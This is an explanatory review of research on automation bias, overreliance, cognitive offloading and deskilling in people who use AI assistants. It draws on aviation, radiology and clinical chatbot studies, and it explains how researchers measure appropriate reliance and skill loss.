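# Automation bias, overreliance and cognitive offloading: what experiments show about AI assistance and users' critical thinking

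## What automation bias, overreliance and cognitive offloading mean

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contradicting evidence or one's own correct judgement. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits named it in the 1990s, and it now matters wherever people work with an AI assistant. Researchers in two related fields study what happens when people hand part of their thinking to a tool (cognitive offloading) and whether they can still do the work once the tool is gone (deskilling).

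Suppose a radiologist reads chest scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, using software that draws a box around anything suspicious before she has made up her mind. On one scan, the software marks a harmless blood vessel. The neighbouring slices show that it is a vessel, but she reports a nodule. This is a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. The next scan has a real nodule but no box, and she reports the scan as clear. This is an omission error, which means failing to act because the system gave no prompt. She made both errors while using the software, so they don't measure how well she can read scans without it.

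Suppose she has also stopped searching the edges of the lung and looks mainly where the boxes are. This is cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task. It may do no harm. If the software finds every nodule and marks nothing else, she finishes sooner and can work this way for years without an error.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had. A consultant who searched lung images well ten years ago may have lost that skill after working with software that marks nodules, while a trainee who has used the software since her first day may never learn it. With the software switched off, the two might miss the same nodules, but only the consultant has been deskilled. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call the trainee's case "upskilling inhibition". Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical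 decision support*, calls it never-skilling, and adds mis-skilling, in which a user absorbs the system's errors into later reasoning. To show deskilling, a study needs a record of how well the consultant used to perform. Because the trainee never had the skill, a study can only show what she missed by comparing her with trainees who learned without the software.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, measured case by case. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe overreliance partly as trust that exceeds the system's real accuracy. The definition based on behaviour is easier to test, because experimenters can see which advice a person followed but can only ask about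 trust. Researchers also disagree about whether automation complacency, meaning reduced attention to a machine that usually works, is a separate phenomenon or the same one under another name.

### From the control room to the cockpit

The worry that automatic help erodes skill is decades old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined it in industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But taking over requires skills that watching does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators also tend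 to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. The more often people use knowledge, the more easily they retrieve it, and an operator's understanding of a plant "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". The people then monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. She wrote that they were "riding on their skills" and that later generations would not have those skills. Her paper therefore already contains the distinction between losing an ability and never gaining it.

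Bainbridge extended the argument to computers that advise operators. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the steps, and gets no practice in working them out. She also speculated that a display so clear that nobody has to think about it might teach operators less about the plant, since people remember best what they have processed for meaning. She based her argument on other people's studies of control and vigilance, and did not measure anyone's skill before and after automation. Johannsen and Rouse, whose work she cited, found that pilots on autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but planned more in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

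In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues shifted the focus from the loss of skill over time to individual decisions. Their paper *Automation Bias* defined the bias by the errors of omission and commission that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, in this case roughly that nothing is wrong if the computer gives no warning.

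*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the programme's most informative experiment, in which 80 students used a desktop flight simulator. Over eight short flights, each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

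Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students would therefore have caught most of the events they missed if they had worked without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% for both alerts and instructions when it was 94% for each.

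Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they got 83.03 right and the unaided students got 71.85. By subtraction, on the twelve events where the aid failed, the aided students got about 5.6 right and the unaided students about 11.8. The aid therefore added about an eighth of a correct response each time it worked and lost about half of one each time it failed. If the students had kept the same habits with a worse aid, the net gain would have disappeared once it failed on roughly one event in five. The data show both a strong automation bias and a net gain, but they don't show how the aid affected skill, since no student used it and then flew without it.

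Trained pilots made the same kinds of error. In simulator trials described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the experimenters' own attempts to make pilots feel accountable made no significant difference, so the pilots who already felt accountable may simply have been more careful to begin with.

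### Offloading and the calculator

The idea of cognitive offloading came from a different part of psychology. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) defined it as the use of physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so as to reduce mental demand. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. They reviewed research on what leads people to offload and how offloading affects their thinking. Unlike automation bias, offloading does not involve error by definition, so whether it does harm has to be tested.

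Cognitive offloading can be sensible. An accountant who adds up a column with a calculator is faster and more accurate, and has attention left to consider whether the figures make sense. Her mental arithmetic may get rusty, but she may reasonably not care. The same calculator is a problem for a nine-year-old in a lesson meant to teach adding. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* (2026) locates the educational risk in offloading the operations that make up the learning itself, such as organising evidence or making a judgement.

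The comparison with AI is limited because a calculator takes over computation, while generative AI can also take over reasoning and evaluation, as *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (2026) points out. A user needs those abilities to notice a wrong answer. The accountant can catch a mistyped figure because she still has a rough idea of what the total should be.

People are not especially good at deciding when to offload. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, report from earlier work that people tend to offload more than they need to, and to offload more if they were previously allowed to. Low confidence in their own performance may be one reason. Some experiments found that people had poorer memory for statements they had typed into a computer or objects they had photographed, but attempts to replicate such findings have not always succeeded. In 2016 Risko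 said in a press release carried by Technology Networks that there was not much research yet on long-term consequences. Florean and colleagues still call the long-term concerns "mainly speculative".

### Why a good result with AI does not show learning

Assisted performance is how well a person does while the AI is available, and unaided performance is how well they do without it, usually after a period of use. Suppose the radiologist and her software together read 95 out of 100 scans correctly. That score is equally consistent with her having learned a great deal from the boxes and with her no longer being able to find a nodule without them. To find out which is true, researchers have to switch the software off, as in a withdrawal test, which compares former users with people who never had the AI.

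An aid may change how people do a task, not just how well they do it. In an earlier study by Florean and colleagues, people planned routes on maps, some of them with a pen. On the difficult maps the pen helped, and the better planners with a pen were those with good visual search, while the better planners without one were those with good spatial working memory. Scores with and without the pen depended on different abilities, so one would be a poor guide to the other.

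Greengrass draws another reason for caution from research on learning: conditions that make a skill harder to learn can also make it last longer and carry over better to new situations. Users may therefore learn less from a smooth session with an assistant than from a clumsy one without it, but good assisted performance is not evidence that they failed to learn.

What a person might learn from the software also has several parts. Transfer is applying what was learned to cases or tasks that differ from those practised, as when the radiologist moves to a hospital with another scanner. Feature weight is how strongly a piece of information affects her judgement. Years of seeing the software's boxes might teach her to worry more about a spot's ragged edge and less about its size, which could be an improvement or a mistake learned from the software. Calibration is the match between her confidence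 and her actual accuracy. It can get worse while her accuracy stays the same, for instance if she starts to credit herself with the software's successes.

### What the studies mean by critical thinking

Researchers in this literature measure "critical thinking" in different ways. Some give a reasoning test with right and wrong answers. Others plant a mistake and see who notices it, or check whether people withhold judgement when the evidence is weak. Many ask participants how much mental effort they put in. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) used the phrase differently, to mean the skills that let a pilot adapt to unexpected situations.

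These measures can give conflicting results for the same person. Just after shutting down an engine in response to the false fire message, the pilots in the simulator wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. In Skitka's study, students with the aid reported as much effort as those without it but missed more than ten times as many of the events the aid did not flag.

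A reasoning test measures how well people can reason when asked to, while a planted error measures whether they do so unprompted. Counting the errors people catch can mislead, because a radiologist who rejects every AI suggestion will never make a commission error but will also lose the good advice. Withholding judgement is similarly hard to interpret, since it is wise on an ambiguous scan but useless on a plain one. A drop in reported effort may mean careless thinking or that the tool removed some drudgery. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for Chinese college students, found that those who reported more offloading to AI also showed less monitoring of their own thinking, but it warns against concluding from this that offloading is good or bad.

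### Practice replaced, or examples supplied

There are two broad expectations about how relying on software affects people over time. One, which follows Bainbridge, is that people's abilities decline or never form because they don't practise on the cases the software solves. Natali and colleagues connect this view with the principle "use it or lose it".

The other expectation is that people will learn from AI suggestions, because each one is also an example. A trainee who reads scans alone may never find out which of her judgements were wrong, whereas software can show her hundreds of marked nodules and correct her at once. Natali and colleagues note that AI systems can work as training tools, through adaptive tutoring or decision aids designed to maintain clinical judgement. Bainbridge's own premise that knowledge grows through use and feedback lends this some support, since an assistant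 may add feedback while taking away use. But the software can correct the trainee's judgement only if she forms one before seeing the mark, and if the mark is wrong, she learns the wrong thing.

People in the field often think AI can both erode and build skills. Turner, a researcher whom JMIR quoted in 2026, sees deskilling where AI replaces mental effort and "sparks of potential upskilling" where it requires effort, a view based partly on anecdotal evidence. The medical literature on deskilling offered little firmer evidence a year earlier. Natali and colleagues class six of the 22 papers in the systematic part of their review as interview studies and the rest as reviews, essays or opinion pieces. Some of these papers treated over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, and others treated it as the result.

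If lost practice has the larger effect, former users should do worse in a withdrawal test than people who never had the AI. If the examples have the larger effect, former users should do better, including on unfamiliar cases. Both effects could also occur in one person. A radiologist whose software marks every nodule gets little practice at searching but sees many nodules, so she might become worse at finding them and better at judging the ones she finds.

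## How to measure an effect that could go either way

If the radiologist has become worse at finding nodules but better at judging them, the two changes could cancel out in a single score. To detect both, researchers have to measure how she treats the software's advice while she has it, and then what she can do without it. They don't yet agree on how to measure her treatment of the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found three competing views of what it is.

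### How far people move towards advice

The older measures come from research on how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question, sees the advice and answers again. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the radiologist first estimates that a nodule is 8 mm wide, the software gives 12 mm, and she settles on 11 mm. She moved 3 mm of the 4 mm between her estimate and the software's, so the weight of advice is 3/4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined if the advice matches her first estimate. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from a group who all moved halfway to the software's estimate or from a group in which half adopted the advice and half ignored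 it.

For yes-or-no answers, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two fractions. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that agreement does not distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this problem.

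But none of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. The radiologist should have moved a little further if the nodule was 12 mm wide, and not at all if it was 8 mm. Asking her how much she trusts the software doesn't help either. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

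Under the case-by-case definition of appropriate reliance, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes as common, people still get credit for agreeing with advice they didn't need. The definition also counts people as overreliant when they are wrong at first, receive the same wrong answer from the AI and stick to it, although the AI changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis show this in a table of the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

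Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out every case in which the advice only confirms the first answer. They calculate two rates from the rest:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

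Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with wrong advice on half of them. Among participants who saw no explanation of the advice, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The first figure casts doubt on that, because participants kept their answers almost as often when the AI was right to disagree (70%) as when it was wrong to disagree (72%). In a second group, who saw which words had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance was 39% and relative self-reliance was 69%, which is better evidence that people were telling good advice from bad.

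Both rates require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, and asking for one may change what they do. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may stick to a guess once they have made it, and that many real decisions don't include an independent guess. Because 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this two-step procedure, the literature may overstate how often people reject advice.

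The rates are also hard to compare between people of different skill. Relative AI reliance uses only the cases a person got wrong before seeing the AI's advice. An expert gets few cases wrong, and those are probably difficult, while a novice also gets many easy ones wrong. If practice with an AI changes someone's first answers, their rates before and after the practice will come from different sets of cases.

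### Discrimination and leaning

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how strongly they lean towards one response. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it to analyse reliance. Let H be the rate at which a person follows right advice and F the rate at which she follows wrong advice. The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

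d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures discrimination. It is zero if she follows right and wrong advice equally often. The second, c, measures her general leaning, called the criterion or response bias. It is negative if she tends to accept advice and positive if she tends to reject it. The formulas assume that her impressions of right and wrong advice vary by the same amount.

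When researchers count only disagreements, H equals relative AI reliance and F equals one minus relative self-reliance. The hotel-review averages give a d′ of only about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people clearly leaned against the AI's advice. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, they would often have done better to follow it more.

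Separating the two numbers also changes how to read an apparent improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice more often will raise appropriate reliance, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

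If someone follows none of the wrong advice, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. The paper also treats the AI's errors as the signal, so a "hit" means correcting an error. This leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c, so readers comparing studies have to check how the researchers defined the signal.

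### Two users of the same assistant

Suppose an AI answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80. Two people use it, and each makes the final decision. Because there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong suggestion always gives the right one.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed, of 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong suggestions followed, of 20 | 15 | 5 |
| H | 0.95 | 0.75 |
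| F | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| d′ | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| c | −1.16 | 0 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 81 | 75 |

User B is better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but User A makes more correct decisions. B catches 10 more of the AI's mistakes than A does, but also rejects 16 more of its right answers. A does slightly better than the AI alone, while B does five points worse than the AI.

Judged case by case, A overrelied 15 times, once for each piece of wrong advice she followed. Schoeffer and colleagues also label users by the total number of suggestions they follow. A user who follows more suggestions than the AI gets right overrelies, and one who follows fewer underrelies. By this measure, A overrelied because she followed 91 suggestions, and B underrelied because he or she followed 65.

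If each user's ability to discriminate stayed the same and only her leaning could change, A would do very slightly better by accepting even more advice. Under the signal detection model, the leaning that gives the most correct decisions is c = ln(0.2/0.8)/d′, where 0.2 and 0.8 are the shares of wrong and right suggestions. This is about −1.43 for A and −1.03 for B. If B accepted more advice, moving her leaning to −1.03, she would make about 84 correct decisions, more than A or the AI.

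This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If following a wrong suggestion does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, B's decisions are better overall than A's. If it does four times as much harm, B's neutral leaning is best, and A accepts far too much. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly defines overreliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. The comparison also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right on only 60 cases and both users kept the same habits, A would make 67 correct decisions and B would still make 75.

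Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed the same tension in published studies. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to need to rely on it more, but most of their lost points may come from accepting its wrong advice, which looks like overreliance. The paper compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer. The reliance loss is the points she would lose if she had to accept advice as often as the real person does. The rest of the gap between her and the real person is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases. This standard is more demanding than adjusting A's leaning, because it includes what A could have noticed but didn't.

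Such studies also need many cases. A and B each saw only 20 wrong suggestions, so the standard error of the difference between their d′ values is about 0.5, which is larger than the difference itself (0.38). If A and B were real people, these 100 cases would not be enough to conclude with confidence that B was the better judge of advice.

### When the assistant is a chatbot

These measures work best when an AI gives one answer that is clearly right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they fail for chatbots. A user may talk with a chatbot for an hour, accept its outline, reject two of its facts and adopt its framing of the question. Such a conversation has no single moment of reliance to count, and career advice may have no right answer to compare it with.

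Researchers have proposed measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final draft, how the user adopts suggestions from one turn to the next, and whether the user clicks on sources. These records would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether the reliance was appropriate, because a user who copies a paragraph unchanged may have checked every sentence.

For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting a user as overreliant if she relies on the chatbot and doesn't achieve her goal. This measure depends partly on luck, since someone can take sound career advice and still not get the job. For factual tasks, they also recommend controlled studies with planted errors, so that researchers know which parts of the output are wrong.

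### Taking the AI away

Users A and B might both do the task very well without the AI, or both do it very badly, and only a withdrawal test can show which. Researchers should randomly assign people to practise with or without the AI, because people who choose to use it may already differ from those who don't, for instance in skill or interest.

Comparing AI users with people who never had the AI is just as important. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after routine AI use. Sánchez classes this as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because a before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes from the same period.

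Researchers need a record of earlier performance to tell deskilling from missed learning, and a pretest provides one. If the pretest is as hard as the final test, people who have lost skill score lower than they did before, and people who have missed learning improve less than other participants.

Removing the AI also changes the screen, and people may do worse for a while because they are surprised or annoyed. In a fractions experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the control group a sidebar too. It showed solutions the group had already seen, and it disappeared at the same point as the AI group's chatbot sidebar. Both groups therefore saw a similar change on the screen, though losing a chatbot may still be more frustrating than losing old solutions.

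Researchers can learn more by varying whether people have AI during training and during the task that follows. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, randomly assigned 336 medical trainees to have AI while training, while making diagnoses afterward, at both stages or at neither. Comparing the two groups who diagnosed without AI shows how training with it affected what trainees learned, and comparing the two groups who trained without AI shows how much it helps when it is available only during diagnosis. The group with AI at both stages matters too, because a radiologist who will always have the software needs to work well with it, including when it is wrong.

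Practice is hard to equalise because AI users often finish sooner. If both groups practise on the same 50 scans, the AI users may spend half as long thinking about them. If both groups practise for an hour, the AI users may see twice as many scans. Fixing the number of scans tests what happens when people use AI to save time, while fixing the time tests what happens when they use it to get through more work. In their training stage, He and colleagues fixed both, with 25-minute workshops on the same ten cases.

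Losing more participants from one group than the other can create a false effect. Suppose 80 people in each group of 100 can do fractions and score 80% on the final test, while the other 20 can't and score 20%. Both groups average 68%. If the researchers exclude everyone who failed the practice problems, the control group loses the 20 people who can't do fractions, while their counterparts in the AI group stay because the chatbot gave them the answers. The control group's average rises to 80%, and AI appears to have lowered scores by 12 points. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, an exclusion rule of this kind removed 43 of 163 control participants and only 6 of 191 AI users. Researchers can avoid this problem by basing exclusions on a pretest, which everyone takes before the AI can affect their answers. They can also report results for everyone they assigned to a group, including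 those who left, if they can still test them.

The timing of the test also affects the result. An immediate test picks up fatigue and the shock of losing the AI along with any change in skill. A test a week or a month later shows what lasted, and as Greengrass's point about difficult practice suggests, the group that does better on the first day may not do better later. The choice of test items matters too. For the radiologist, near transfer would mean new scans from the same scanner, and far transfer might mean scans from another hospital or of another organ. Someone who has only memorised the practice scans will fail both tests, while someone who has learned how nodules look on one machine will pass the near-transfer test but may fail the far-transfer one.

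### Finding out what people learned

Two radiologists can get the same scans right for different reasons. One way to find out how they decide is to have each of them judge many scans without the AI, record the features of every scan, and fit a regression:

log-odds of calling a nodule cancerous = b₀ + b₁ × edge raggedness + b₂ × size + b₃ × density

Each coefficient from b₁ on estimates the weight of one feature with the others held constant. Researchers can compare the weights of former AI users with those of a control group and with the weights that best predict the real diagnoses. They can also fit the same equation to the AI's answers. If the AI and its former users both give too much weight to size, the users probably learned this mistake from the AI.

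This works only if the features vary separately. If all the large nodules in the test are also ragged, the regression can't show which feature she used. Inconsistent answers shrink all the weights in this kind of regression, so a tired radiologist may seem to care less about everything. The ratio between two weights is then more reliable than their size. A simple sum will also miss a rule such as "a ragged edge matters only in a large nodule" unless researchers add a term for it.

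New items can reveal the difference more directly. If all the practice nodules were either large and ragged or small and smooth, a trainee could classify every one correctly by looking at size alone. Her answer on a small, ragged nodule would show which feature she relies on.

An experiment on category learning shows why even this may not be enough. In *Now you know it, now you don't*, Conaway and Kurtz taught 75 students to sort simple house-like figures into two categories. The figures differed in door position and roof shape, and in training either feature alone identified the category. After 32 practice trials with feedback, the students sorted 64 figures covering all combinations of door and roof, then pictures that showed only a door or only a roof.

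Of the 69 students in the analysis, 58 sorted the new figures by one feature (34 by the roof and 24 by the door), and the other 11 used both. All three groups had learned at about the same speed in training, though the task may have been too easy for a difference to appear. When tested on single features, students who had sorted by one feature were more accurate on that feature. Surprisingly, they were also better than chance on the one they had ignored, and some knew it perfectly. About 22% did better on the ignored feature than on the one they had used.

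Testing students on new figures showed which knowledge they used, and testing them on single features showed what else they knew. This distinction matters for research on AI. Suppose trainees who practised with the software ignore the edges of nodules on a later test. They may never have learned that edges matter, or they may know it but have got into the habit of looking at size, in which case they might need only a reminder. To find out which, researchers would have to test edges alone, which is harder with real scans than with drawings of doors.

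People's errors are another source of evidence. He et al. counted how often trainees in the same group misdiagnosed the same scans, and calculated how much these shared errors reduced the accuracy of a three-person majority vote.

They also measured calibration:

calibration = −|mean confidence − accuracy|

The trainees rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Since a guess between two answers is right half the time, He and colleagues converted a rating of 1 to 50% and a rating of 10 to 100%. A perfect score is 0, and a trainee with a mean confidence of 85% who gets 70% of cases right scores −0.15.

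The formula is easy to use but lenient. Someone who is right on 75 of 100 cases could be completely certain about all 25 of her mistakes and average 67% confidence on her right answers. Her mean confidence would be 75%, so she would get a perfect score. The formula also doesn't show whether people are overconfident or underconfident. If they start out overconfident, their calibration score will improve whenever their accuracy does, even if they have learned nothing about when to doubt themselves.

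### When the groups look the same

Since AI could improve or weaken people's skills, researchers should normally test for both. A two-sided hypothesis predicts a difference without specifying its direction. Schemmer and colleagues used one for relative self-reliance, because explanations might help people notice bad advice or might make the AI look more competent than it was. A one-sided test for harm has slightly more power to detect harm, but it can't distinguish a large gain from no effect.

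Experiments often find neither a statistically significant gain nor a statistically significant loss, which doesn't prove that AI had no effect. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, former AI users skipped 10% of the test problems and the control group skipped 7%, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.26). This result is compatible with AI having made no difference to how readily people gave up, but also with an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation, which could matter if it happened every day.

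To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely within the chosen limits. For the skipped problems, this interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the groups would count as equivalent with limits of ±0.3 but not ±0.2. Because the conclusion can depend on the limits, researchers should justify them and set them before collecting data. Berger and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the same idea, treating differences in accuracy of up to one percentage point as practically zero.

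Equivalence tests need large samples. If AI practice made no difference, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Liu and colleagues had about 290 per group, which is large for this field.

When only one direction matters, researchers can run a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse by more than a set amount. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that used one for interval cancers, the cancers that appear between two screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are evidence against a large increase but don't establish a decrease. The same review reports a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning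 and doctors without it scored 74%, with a p-value of 0.60. That p-value alone can't show whether GPT-4 made no difference or the trial was too small to detect one.

Even a convincing average of zero can result from two real effects that cancel out. To detect both changes in the radiologist, researchers would have to score searching and judging separately. For example, they could have her search some unmarked scans and then judge nodules they have already located.

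## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

Researchers can plant errors in an AI's advice instead of waiting for a good system to fail. These experiments measure how well people perform with the AI, and those that include a group or a round without it also show whether people would have done better alone.

### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

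According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Accuracy therefore differed little by experience except when the AI was wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the software got right would not find out who could catch its mistakes.

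These figures don't show how far wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' accuracy from what they could do alone, because the experiment had no round without suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging noted that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. The 79.7% already includes any help that the right suggestions gave. The data are consistent with inexperienced radiologists rating 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, in which case right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. They are also consistent with a baseline of only 40%, which would make the gain about 40 points and the loss about 20.

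A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include an unaided round. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI wrongly marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

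Without the AI, the three groups were about equally good at leaving the harmless vessels alone. The inexperienced readers could often make the right judgement, but they gave it up when the software's output contradicted it. Each group's 30 readings came from only a few people, so one unusually trusting reader could have changed the result considerably.

These are commission errors. An eye-tracking study tested omission errors by having ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they found, was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less often and for less time with the AI. This resembles the behaviour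 of the imagined radiologist who stops searching where the software draws no boxes.

Readers who find fewer of the cancers an AI misses may still find as many cancers overall. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses the other ten. If detection of those ten fell by 32 percentage points, readers would find about three fewer of them. They would make up that loss if the AI's marks raised detection of the other 90 by four percentage points. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study's overall results don't show how often gains would offset losses in a clinic.

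### Diagnoses from a chatbot

A radiologist can verify a box drawn on a scan by looking at it again, but checking a diagnosis may take almost as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference could be why AI has helped doctors more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. No trial in that review tested this directly.

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians with some training in AI still follow a language model's mistakes. They gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They randomly assigned each physician access to either the model's unaltered suggestions or a version with serious errors planted in three of the cases. Consulting the model was optional. The physicians who had access to the planted errors reasoned less accurately than the others.

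The trial shows that physicians still had some vulnerability to the AI's errors after the course, but it doesn't measure how much the course helped. Everyone in the trial had taken it, so it may have prevented most of the damage or none. To measure its effect, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of untrained physicians who saw the same errors.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Apparent automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to believe advisers who seem competent. An AI could still do more harm than a colleague with the same error rate, because thousands of doctors can consult the same system and make the same mistake.

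Doctors may also reach the AI's wrong answer on their own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model from written cases. An AI assistant listened to every conversation and produced possible diagnoses. The doctor could see these diagnoses in 140 randomly chosen consultations but not in the other 120.

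The researchers planted no errors, but they chose difficult cases, and the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. When doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. When they couldn't see it, their first diagnosis still matched it 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms pointed both the doctor and the assistant to the wrong diagnosis.

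The difference of 17 points is a much better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8% alone, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so the trial doesn't establish that seeing the wrong suggestions had any effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, didn't make this correction. It counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, though some residents may have made the same errors without seeing the suggestion.

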